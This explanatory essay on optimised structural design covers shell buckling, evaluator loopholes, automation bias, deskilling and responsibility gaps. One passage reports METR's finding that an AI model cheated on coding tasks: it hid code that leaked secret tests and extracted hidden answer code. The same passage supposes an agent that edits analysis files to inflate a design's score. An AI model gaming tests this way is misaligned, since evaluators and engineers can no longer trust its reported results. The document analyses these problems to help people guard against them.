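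Thin shells can fail far below their theoretical load. Thompson and Sieber (2015), in *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures*, describe a 1939 test in which a brass hemisphere, a model of the Palomar observatory dome, failed at about a quarter of the theoretical pressure. A large storage sphere failed at about a tenth, although it had seams and manholes that the theory ignored. Spheres under pressure and cylinders under end compression have many buckling modes at the same load because of their shape, without anyone optimising for it, so a wide range of imperfections can weaken them. A machine that brings several buckling loads together may give an ordinary structure some of the same weakness.

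J. Michael T. Thompson has also examined how such structures respond to a knock. A compressed shell below its buckling load resembles a ball in a hollow whose rim gets lower as the load rises, so near the theoretical limit a small sideways disturbance is enough to push the ball out. Thompson and Sieber propose measuring the height of the rim on a real specimen by pressing a rod into the side of the loaded shell and recording the force. The area under the curve of force against the rod's displacement, up to the point where the force returns to zero, is the energy a disturbance would need to buckle the shell. They tested the idea by computer simulation.

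Hutchinson and Koiter criticised the "naive approach" of designing a structure so that local and overall buckling occur at the same stress. How much imperfections weaken such a design is less certain. Koiter and Pignataro later concluded that the classical formulas may exaggerate the effect van der Neut found, except for vanishingly small imperfections. Maquoi and Massonnet calculated the collapse load of square box columns of constant weight and found that it varied very little around the point where the two buckling loads are equal. Imperfect columns lack the sharp peak in strength predicted by theory, so a designer should be able to move away from that point with little loss of strength.

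Coinciding modes still arise in current software. When two buckling loads become equal, the usual methods for deciding where to move material become unreliable, because the lowest load no longer changes smoothly with the design. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026) offers a way to tell modes that truly coincide at the optimum from modes that are merely close. This helps the software find the optimum more accurately, but it does not make a structure with coinciding modes less sensitive to imperfections.

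### Loopholes in the evaluator

The optimizer's curse can arise from random errors alone. An evaluator may also have a systematic flaw that gives certain designs far too high a score. A person who draws one sensible design will probably never encounter this flaw, but a search that follows high scores is likely to find it, and more likely the longer it runs.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people who ran them. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software for a safety-critical system, the gear that stops aircraft on a carrier. A cable catches the aircraft, and brakes on two drums slow it. Good solutions should have taken many generations, but almost perfect ones appeared at once. They applied a braking force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's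 memory and rolled over to zero. In the evaluation, zero counted as no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so these solutions got a perfect score.

Other searches met their written requirements in useless ways. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A program meant to repair faulty sorting software made the software return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

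Repairing the evaluator does not always solve the problem. Physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their energy model and ran the search again. The new results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

A simulation can be wrong about an optimised design because engineers usually validate it on designs like those they already build, while a search can move to designs where nobody has checked it against a physical test. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in the 1990s, his physics program handled typical motion well, but its errors built up during very fast movements, and some creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. A simulation's good record on ordinary designs is therefore weak evidence that it is right about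 an unusual one. The skewed blocks in the Sleipner model were a similar flaw, although people had drawn that design.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection does not show how often such failures occur. They also point out that search is good at finding bugs. Feldt's result led to work on using evolution to test software. An engineer can likewise let the machine search for designs with implausibly good scores, then repair the evaluator before relying on it.

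AI agents add to the problem because they can write and run code, and may be able to read or change the evaluator. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions, and this code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

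METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a human decision about which successes to accept. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in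 its documentation for the model.

These were programming tasks, so we cannot infer from the figures how often an agent would do the same when designing a bracket. But structural software offers similar opportunities. An agent that can edit the analysis files could raise a design's score by coarsening the mesh at a highly stressed corner or moving a support. A reviewer has to examine the files as well as the score to catch this.

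### Designing for uncertainty

Engineers have developed two methods that deal with uncertainty inside the search. Robust optimisation requires a design to work throughout a stated range of conditions:

minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U

Here u stands for the uncertain quantities, such as loads or manufacturing errors, and U is the set of values they may take. If U includes an extra 20 kN on every bar of the four-bar frame, the machine adds enough steel to carry it. The frame then weighs 32% more than the first optimised version, but 31% less than a one-size frame that could carry the same loads.

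Reliability-based optimisation gives the uncertain quantities probabilities and limits the chance of failure:

minimise f(x), subject to P[gᵢ(x, u) > 0] ≤ p

Suppose the load on a part averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 10 kN, the part's strength has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, and both are normally distributed. To keep the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000, the part needs an average strength of 146 kN.

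Both methods can remove much of the danger from a specified uncertainty. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures*, published in the *Journal of Engineering Mechanics*, applied random shape errors to a column on an elastic foundation and found that they significantly changed the best design. A machine that accounts for imperfections is also less likely to make failure modes coincide, because it can calculate the resulting loss of strength.

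But the methods cover only what someone has put into U or given a probability. In the last example, suppose the evaluator has overestimated the average strength by 16%, as may happen with the best of 1,000 candidates. The true average is then about 126 kN, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 70. The software would still report 1 in 10,000, because its inputs did not include the evaluator's possible error.

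Even when engineers name an uncertainty, they may describe only part of it. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) optimised a cylinder stiffened with rings. The cylinder's shape errors could have had 2 to 6 waves around the whole shell and 10 to 20 between the rings. The study included one pattern of each kind, with 2 and 14 waves, because these were the most dangerous for the initial design. Other patterns may become more dangerous as the search changes the design, and the paper recommends that a finer study consider more patterns and update them at each step. Measurement cannot fully resolve the uncertainty either, because Shen and Wadee report that researchers have no agreed method for determining the size and distribution of imperfections in real thin-walled members.

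Engineers need cruder protection against uncertainties that nobody has identified. They can add a general margin, set a minimum thickness, require the local buckling load to be well above the overall one, or restrict the search to designs they have test results for. Each of these worsens the design's score on the measure being optimised, so the machine will not include them unless someone makes them constraints.

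### The case that optimised designs are safer

Conventional design has its own dangers, because an engineer who works by hand may check only the few load cases that seem worst and miss a worse one. A machine can check hundreds and add material wherever any of them requires it. This advantage is old. DESAP 2, a minimum-weight design program that Kiusalaas and Reddy wrote for NASA, set no limit on the number of load conditions when the constraint was stress. A machine can also search for the worst combination of loads and defects, which a tired engineer late in a project is unlikely to do.

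This argument is convincing for hazards on the list. If most failures come from known load cases that nobody had time to check, optimisation should prevent more failures than it causes. It gives no such protection against hazards missing from the list. For those, the result depends on what people do with the material the machine saves.

In the four-bar frame, for example, the designer could give the machine as much steel as the one-size frame contains and ask for the lowest peak stress instead of the lightest frame. The machine would share out the steel in proportion to the loads, and every bar would carry about 94 MPa instead of the permitted 150. The unlisted 20 kN on each bar would then raise the peak stress to 156 MPa, compared with 180 MPa in the one-size frame, so this optimised frame is safer even against a load that nobody foresaw.

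The advantage lasts until the extra load reaches about 35 kN per bar, and it depends on where the load falls. If all the extra load falls on the lightest bar, the optimised frame can take only 18 kN more before that bar exceeds the permitted stress, while the one-size frame can take 70 kN.

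## How people come to rely too much on generated designs

Optimisation protects a structure only against hazards that someone has listed, so a person still has to notice what the list leaves out. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, watched 20 mechanical designers try to do this while designing a light, strong bracket to hold a ship's engine. They used Fusion 360, a commercial design program whose Generative Design feature runs the optimisation. All of them knew the program, but none had used this feature before.

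Five of the designers worked without help. All five specified the loads wrongly, so the software optimised their brackets for the wrong loads. Each designer then looked through about 20 generated options and picked three to submit. Even the best of each designer's three failed the researchers' structural analysis.

Gmeiner and colleagues point to "cognitive offloading", in which people hand part of their thinking to a tool. In conventional modelling, a designer shapes a part, tests it and reshapes it, which gives several chances to discover a wrong load. With the generative tool, the designer enters every requirement at the start and the tool then shapes the part. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the study designed the bracket the conventional way, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from the tool and how much from unfamiliarity with it.

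### Four ways to miss a flaw

Suppose a designer receives the 10 by 89.4 mm steel bar, which the software sized only for a downward load. The designer could miss the danger of a sideways push for four reasons.

One reason people rely too much on generated designs is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a designer thinks a bar looks thin but drops the doubt because the software reports a pass. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, a designer may never consider a sideways push because no warning appeared.

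Complacency is a lapse of attention. A designer who stops opening the list of loads after fifty bars have turned out sound is complacent, even if the next bar is sound too, because the fault is skipping the check.

Design fixation means staying within one line of thinking. For example, a designer may adjust the width and depth of a bar but never consider a tube, which would resist a push from any side. Designers can become fixated even if they don't trust the machine.

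The designer may also have lost the skill to check a design, or never had it. A reminder to pay attention will not help someone who reads the list of loads and feels uneasy but cannot work out what a sideways push would do.

### How much trust is justified

Nobody can check everything, so relying on a machine is not a fault in itself. A simple rule shows when it becomes one. Let p be the chance that a design has a serious flaw, d the chance that a particular check finds it, L the loss if the flaw gets through, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

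p × d × L > c

If one generated design in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a check finds half of these flaws, and a failure costs $10 million, the check is worth up to $5,000 per design. An engineer who skips this check when it costs $500 relies too much on the machine, even if the design turns out to be sound.

It is hard to know p. Fifty sound designs in a row rule out only error rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence, even though they feel like strong evidence. Tan applies the same arithmetic to automatic checkers. The designs also count as evidence only if someone has tested them.

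Trust can be reasonable when later checks are strong. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports interviews with engineers who use generative AI, including computer chip designers. None of the engineers saw its inaccuracy as a reason not to use it. In chip design, verification and validation take up more than half of the development effort and regularly catch errors. A one-off roof gets no comparable testing before people stand under it, so the same attitude would be harder to defend there.

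To tell whether people rely too much on generated designs, researchers need to measure how often people accept sound designs and how often they accept flawed ones. Someone who accepts 95% of sound designs and 60% of flawed ones is too trusting. Someone who rejects half of each is more suspicious but no better at checking. Human-factors researchers call this neglect of useful automation "disuse". A good remedy leads people to reject more flawed designs without also rejecting many sound ones.

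*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then sees wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer. This isolates the machine's influence, but it misses most errors of omission, because a designer who never thought of the sideways push did not start with a correct judgement.

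### Why people accept wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported the classic experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored the instruments in a simple flight simulator, and some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, even though the instruments showed the event correctly to both groups. Many students also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

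People rely too much on generated designs partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Correcting a generated design can take a long time. In Gmeiner and colleagues' task, the solver ran for 30 minutes, so a designer who doubted the result would have to wait another half hour for a new one. The study did not test whether the wait discouraged anyone from running the solver again.

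Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much engineers over-rely on generated designs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of work. Where experts showed bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

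However, Tan cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. These findings are compatible if knowledge of the task reduces the bias without removing it. An optimised design may also fall outside experts' experience, because its shape is unlike anything they have checked before.

Designers both with and without relevant expertise have been observed deferring to a design tool. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) tested a tool that recommends the next part of a gear train. A participant who knew little about gears decided to trust the AI and take its top pick. An experienced gear designer did the same, and when the tool rated every placement as equally likely, he became frustrated instead of using his own intuition. These are single cases, but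 the second shows that a person can have the relevant knowledge and not use it.

Explaining an AI's recommendations can increase over-reliance on them. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendations whether or not they were correct. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

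This suggests that a sketch of the bar with an arrow for every load would help a structural engineer, who could quickly see that no load pushes from the side. A coloured plot of the stresses looks more impressive, but it shows only the stresses that the listed loads produce.

### Why attention fades

Reviewers become complacent because checking usually finds nothing. If one design in 1,000 has a serious flaw and a reviewer sees 200 designs a year, the reviewer will see a flawed one about once every five years. The remaining checks take time and bring no visible benefit, so the reviewer's attention shifts to other work with more obvious problems.

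Experimental evidence is mixed on whether time pressure, which engineers often mention, makes people rely too much on generated designs sooner. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task and the setting.

A second reviewer does not always help. Clayton (2026), in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, gave students a scenario to discuss in which a senior engineer suspects that a junior used AI to produce a design, but the member sizes and load path look reasonable to the senior, who has long experience. If an ordinary building's design looks reasonable to an experienced engineer, it probably is. That impression is much weaker evidence about an optimised structure, which may have no strength to spare. The junior may also have taken less care because a senior would look at the design, while the senior assumes that the junior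 worked it through.

### Fixation on the machine's idea, or on one's own

Designers can find it easier to alter an example than to set it aside, and they can come to see its features as part of the problem. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers short problems and showed some of them an example with known flaws. One task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without using a straw. The example had a straw, and people who had seen it often drew cups with straws anyway.

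Researchers disagree about whether generative AI makes fixation worse. *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025) cites an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which AI-generated images, used as inspiration in a quick exercise, increased fixation. *Inkspire* (2025) reviews contradictory results, including a study in which an AI tool gave people more inspiration than a search engine did, although they rated its ideas as less valuable. It also mentions earlier research in which detailed images caused more fixation than rough sketches. If that holds for engineering, generated parts could cause fixation too, because they arrive as finished three-dimensional models.

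People can also fixate on the forms they already know. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students at an American university, 29 who flew drones as a hobby and 127 who were taking an engineering design course, to choose the best drone from sets of AI-generated designs. The sets contained 2, 8 and 16 drones, and the students saw each set as pictures, as performance figures and as both together. The correct answer was the drone that ranked best in a simulator on hover time, lift, payload and cost.

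In the two-drone problem, about 97% of participants picked the better drone from numbers alone, 65% from numbers and pictures, and 11% from pictures alone, as calculated from the variation in answers that Xu and colleagues report. In the 16-drone problem, only 66 people picked the best drone from the numbers, and 14 of them switched to a more conventional one when they saw the pictures. Participants preferred symmetrical drones with all the propellers at one level. They were also less accurate with larger sets of drones, but the problems differed between sets, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

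This looks like the opposite of over-reliance, since people turned down the machine's best designs. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how accurate the simulator was. Xu and colleagues point out that a picture may reveal things the simulator left out, such as how hard a drone is to service or how it behaves in a crosswind. One student doubted that the top-scoring drone would work in real life. That doubt is sensible, because an unusual design may have come first in the search through errors in the simulator. But a preference for symmetry can also be habit. The experiment cannot distinguish sound judgement from habit, because nobody built and flew the drones.

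Designers may alter a generated part because of how it looks. Saadi and Yang (2023), in *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process*, interviewed six users of such tools in architecture, industrial design and mechanical engineering. One had cut a generated part in half, mirrored it to make it symmetrical and fed it back into the software as a new starting shape. Another described making pieces thicker and squarer so that they would look more resistant, even when they were not. A reviewer who judges such a piece by its appearance will think it is more resistant than it is.

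### How skill declines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can weaken the skills of the people who supervise it. In the industrial plants she wrote about, engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators need practice to stay skilled enough to take over, and automation removes that practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

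The argument applies to design with two differences. Rusty skills are less dangerous in an engineer, who usually has days and can consult a book or a colleague, than in a plant operator, who may have to act within minutes. But the operator has instruments that show when something has gone wrong, while no alarm sounds when a load is missing from the analysis, so the engineer needs enough skill to suspect a mistake without being prompted.

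Some of the most direct evidence of declining skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without the software's help before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

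The study was observational, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. We also can't infer much about engineers from its size. A colonoscopy is a visual search in real time, which a doctor may repeat several times a day. Checking a stress plot or a computer model for something odd is fairly similar, but deciding which loads a structure will face is different because it draws on knowledge that an engineer can write down and look up. The study compared periods only months apart, so engineers' performance may also decline quickly, and experienced engineers may not notice the decline in themselves.

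### Why junior engineers may never learn to check

Most engineers who now check generated designs learned by producing designs themselves, but later engineers may never develop that skill. Bainbridge observed a similar problem in automated plants. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and still drew on that experience, which their successors would lack.

Sizing ordinary beams is dull work, but it provides the long practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein set as conditions for expert intuition. A graduate sizes a roof beam, a senior engineer points out that wind can also lift a roof, and the graduate remembers it next time. This is also the work that software does most cheaply. A firm that automates it saves money immediately, but the harm appears perhaps ten years later, when the graduate has to check a roof alone without that practice, possibly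 for another employer.

In a column for the trade site instrumentation.co.za, the chemical engineer Gavin Halse writes that graduates used to spend about three years in training, often alongside plant operators who knew the equipment intimately. He says many of those operators have retired and the remaining engineers carry heavier workloads. He offers no data, but his account suggests that these changes, as well as AI, are reducing new engineers' chances to learn.

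Deutsch (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked engineering students to accept or reject physics solutions generated by the language model GPT-5.1, some of which were wrong. Students who used AI more often were worse at spotting the errors. More confident students also did slightly worse, though that link was weak. The survey cannot show that AI use caused the poorer results, because students who find the subject hard may use AI more.

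After teaching a class of about 24 students, Clayton concluded that the students must stop treating AI as the expert and become the experts who check it. The students said the activities had made them more aware of the issues, but someone can be aware of the issues and still be unable to find a wrong load.

Saadi and Yang found that even beginners could get results by following a generative tool's procedure, and they ask whether such tools will even out the difference between beginners and experts. The experts they interviewed could still predict what the tool would produce and whether it would work in practice. If beginners hand in equally good designs, a manager can no longer tell from the designs who has this ability.

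Designers can also learn from the same tools. In a companion paper, *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang report that designers came to understand a problem by changing the inputs and watching the results. A graduate could see in an afternoon how a hundred brackets respond to a change of load, which earlier apprentices could not do. But the graduate learns only about the effects that the evaluator includes.

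### When machine advice helps

In *An Empirical Study Measuring the Effects of Generative AI*, 60 engineering students listed the constraints on redeveloping a campus site, either with AI or from their own imagination. All then developed concepts without AI. The students who had used AI listed significantly more constraints and later produced more concepts related to environmental sustainability. Brain imaging indicated that they also made less mental effort in both stages.

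Putting in less effort in one session is not the same as losing skill. The designer of the steel bar needed a longer list of constraints, so an engineer might gain more by asking an AI which loads are missing than by asking it whether a finished design is safe.

In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), Zhang and colleagues gave engineering design teams advice from an AI and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The advice improved the early performance of weak teams but made strong teams perform worse. Saadi and Yang suggest this may be because the teams had to spend effort assessing the suggestions and sometimes misread them.

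Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks tended to show gains. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse.

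For generated designs, this suggests that machines help more with producing options than with choosing among them. The experiments could compare the accuracy of people and machines because the researchers knew the right answers. In structural design, nobody may know how often the evaluator is right about real structures of an unusual shape, so an engineer cannot simply defer to whichever is more accurate.

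### Questions and early estimates

The other 15 designers in Gmeiner and colleagues' study received help from a voice they took for an AI agent, but people were typing the messages. One group heard only questions. Another received suggestions and prompts to plan the work and sketch the forces. A third had specialists from Autodesk, the maker of Fusion 360, who could choose how to help but could not tell the designers what to do. The researchers gave each bracket up to five points for strength, correct loads, sensible weight, room for the bolts and overall size.

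| Help received | Average score | Passed structural analysis | Loads set correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 59 minutes |
| Questions only | 4.0 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 56 minutes |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 82 minutes |
| Specialists' own style | 3.4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 43 minutes |

Questions about the physical object worked well. One designer had applied the load the wrong way round and corrected it after the voice asked which side of the bracket held the engine. Another saw that a generated bracket looked weak but didn't know why. When the voice asked why the solver might have produced that shape, the designer traced the weakness to the loads.

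Questions could also do harm. One designer had the loads right but changed them for the worse after a question about what would happen if the loads were wrong. Another explained a mistaken setup aloud and became more convinced of it. In the planning group, two designers kept their wrong loads even after the voice pointed out the error.

Each group had five people, so the differences between kinds of help mean little, but the gap between help and no help is large. The people behind the voice also knew the task and could see each mistake as it happened, so questions from a printed checklist or an automatic agent might be less well targeted.

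Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement of their own before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations. The benefit depends on what the engineer commits to. If the designer of the steel bar estimates only the stress under the listed load, the estimate will match the software's 150 MPa and seem reassuring, even if a load is missing from the list. Writing down everything that could push, pull or shake the bar first may reveal a load that the software never received.

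To reduce fixation, Xu and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, in which designers compare the options by numbers before looking at pictures. They also suggest showing fewer options at a time. They have not tested either idea as a remedy, and the first could backfire if the pictures contain a real warning.

### Planted errors

A firm could plant flawed designs among those its engineers review. This would counter complacency by making flaws less rare, and it would let the firm measure how well the engineers check. If they find 15 of 20 planted flaws, the firm can estimate their detection rate at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%.

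Some evidence for the method comes from outside design. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. But the researchers warned that this might not stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

In an experiment with 577 people who needed diagrams, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's output (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Using the AI less does not necessarily mean checking its output better, and a reviewer who meets many planted flaws may start to reject sound designs as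 well.

Planted flaws must also resemble real ones. Reviewers who become good at spotting a misplaced decimal point may still overlook a missing load. And the firm needs a reliable way to remove every planted flaw before anyone builds the design.

### Hand calculations and practice without the machine

The main evidence for hand calculation comes from failures such as Sleipner, where a one-line sum would have revealed the faulty shear force. None of the experiments on designers described here tested whether hand calculations help people catch errors in generated designs. A simple sum does make checking easy, and the finding that people make better use of explanations when checking is easy indirectly supports the practice.

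No short formula gives the stress in an irregular optimised bracket, but some simple checks still work. If the bracket carries 20 kN downwards, its supports must together push up with 20 kN, whatever its shape. A different total in the software's output means someone has entered a load or a support wrongly. The check won't reveal a load missing from both the model and the engineer's sum.

Rotating people between automated and manual work is meant to limit the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Similarly, a design office could have each engineer design some parts without the optimisation machine. Budzyń and colleagues' results suggest that such practice is worthwhile, but the researchers did not test whether regular unaided work would have preserved the doctors'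 skill.

Participants in the study of an AI design tool, *StoryEnsemble* (2025), suggested that students should start using AI later in the design process and be made to reflect on its output. The study did not test these suggestions. A junior engineer could follow the same order by designing a part by hand, then running the software on the same brief and explaining every difference to a senior colleague. Some differences will be the junior's mistakes, and others will come from loads or limits that the software was never given. This takes more of the senior colleague's time than approving the software's design, so a firm that wants to work this way has to set aside some of the time the software saves.

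## Whether anyone is responsible for a flaw the machine introduced

Hospitals use ceiling hoists to lift patients out of bed and carry them along a rail. Suppose a machine optimised the bracket that holds such a rail, and the designer specified only the weight hanging straight down. A nurse pulls the hoist sideways to steer a patient round a bed frame. The bracket snaps, and the patient falls and breaks a hip.

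The software generated the thin web of metal that broke. The designer did not ask for it, and the tool developer (the company that built the software) had never heard of the hospital. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that no one is responsible for the harm. Whether they are right depends first on what they mean by "responsible".

### What people mean by "responsible"

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility": role, causal, capacity and liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, revise his list for AI. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, credits Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand with five types, some about past events and some about future conduct. Together these lists give seven senses that matter for the bracket.

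Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The nurse's pull, the missing load and the search all contributed to the fall. The machine is causally responsible for the thin web as a storm is for a fallen tree, without being to blame for it.

Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. A product designer has to consider how people will use the product, and a tool developer has to supply software that works as described. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's actions well enough to be held accountable for them, which the designer has but a toddler does not.

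Accountability, blameworthiness and liability often fall on the same party, but not always. The designer is accountable because the patient is entitled to ask why the list of loads had no sideways pull, and the designer owes an answer even if she did nothing wrong. She is blameworthy only if she did something wrong and had enough control and knowledge to do better. If nurses pull hoists sideways every day, she would have learned this from one conversation on a ward. The manufacturer may be liable whether or not anyone deserves blame, since many countries make producers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault.

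Forward-looking obligation concerns what people must do next. Someone has to inspect the other hoists, add the missing load and warn other users. Van de Poel and Sand distinguish this duty from the "virtue" of being able and inclined to carry it out, which a designer may lack even when she knows her duty.

*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) is right that the word "responsibility" covers several different things, which more precise terms would separate. Even if nobody deserves blame for the flaw in the bracket, the patient can still receive an explanation, compensation and a safer hoist.

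### Matthias's argument for a gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher. Danaher called Matthias's paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023), but researchers now often argue about it.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the result if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A person who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The rule bases responsibility on control. An operator with a manual that describes what the machine will do can decide how to use it.

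Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. The radio signal is delayed by 20 minutes, and the technician loses the vehicle in a hole. We would not blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and it also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision was based on data the vehicle gathered after landing.

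Matthias thinks such cases will become common. His argument, with one premise made explicit, runs:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and enough knowledge of it.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine lack that control and knowledge for a particular output.
3. The machine itself cannot bear blame.
4. So when such an output does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

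Matthias supports the second premise with a history of programming. Early programmers wrote every instruction and could inspect each one. In a neural network, what the program has learned is spread over many numbers that nobody can read directly. In an evolutionary search, the programmer still chooses the symbols that encode a solution. If the search evolves a program instead, a layer of machine-written code comes between the programmer and the product. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

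He does not argue for the third premise. His claim that we must attribute the faulty behaviour to the machine establishes only causal responsibility.

### Testing the premises on a design search

Matthias is right that an engineer who runs an evolutionary search knows its rules but cannot predict which bracket it will produce. But the engineer does not need to predict the bracket, because the search ends before anyone uses it. Unlike the lift system in another of his examples, which goes on learning while it carries passengers, the bracket keeps its shape after the search stops, so the firm can measure it, pull it sideways and break a few copies.

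Matthias also argues that people often cannot supervise learning machines, because the machine has more information than they do, works too fast, or would need supervision by experts nobody can afford. For most brackets, cost is the only one of these obstacles that applies, and a firm that skips a check to save money has still made a choice.

Known rules also help investigators trace a flaw. A topology optimisation program normally returns the same shape from the same inputs and settings. An evolutionary search does too if the software records the seed for its random choices. After the accident, an investigator can add a sideways pull and run the search again. If the thin web disappears, the missing load explains the flaw.

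AI agents fit Matthias's account better. An agent may write the evaluator and fill in a load the request left out, so the designer knows neither the result nor all the rules. She still has some control, because she can choose software that lists its assumptions, as Cui and colleagues' does, and read the list before she releases anything.

The premise about control and knowledge has a different weakness, which is that people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing exactly what it would be. A driver who reads messages at the wheel does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but we blame him because he knew, or should have known, what kind of harm he was risking.

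Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, pointing out in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But blame for carelessness does not require certainty. Suppose a firm releases 500 generated brackets a year, and one in 1,000 has a serious flaw that its checks miss. The chance of releasing at least one flawed bracket is 39% in a year and 92% over five years. Engineers who know these figures cannot tell which bracket will fail, but they know the risk they are imposing and can decide to test more.

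The argument therefore uses "enough knowledge" in two ways. The second premise is true of a design search if "enough knowledge" means knowing in advance exactly what the machine will produce. But if blame required that much, we would have to excuse the driver. Blame requires only that a person could reasonably have known of the danger, and the hoist's designer could have learned of it by asking a nurse. The argument fails for this bracket, though it might still succeed where reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the danger.

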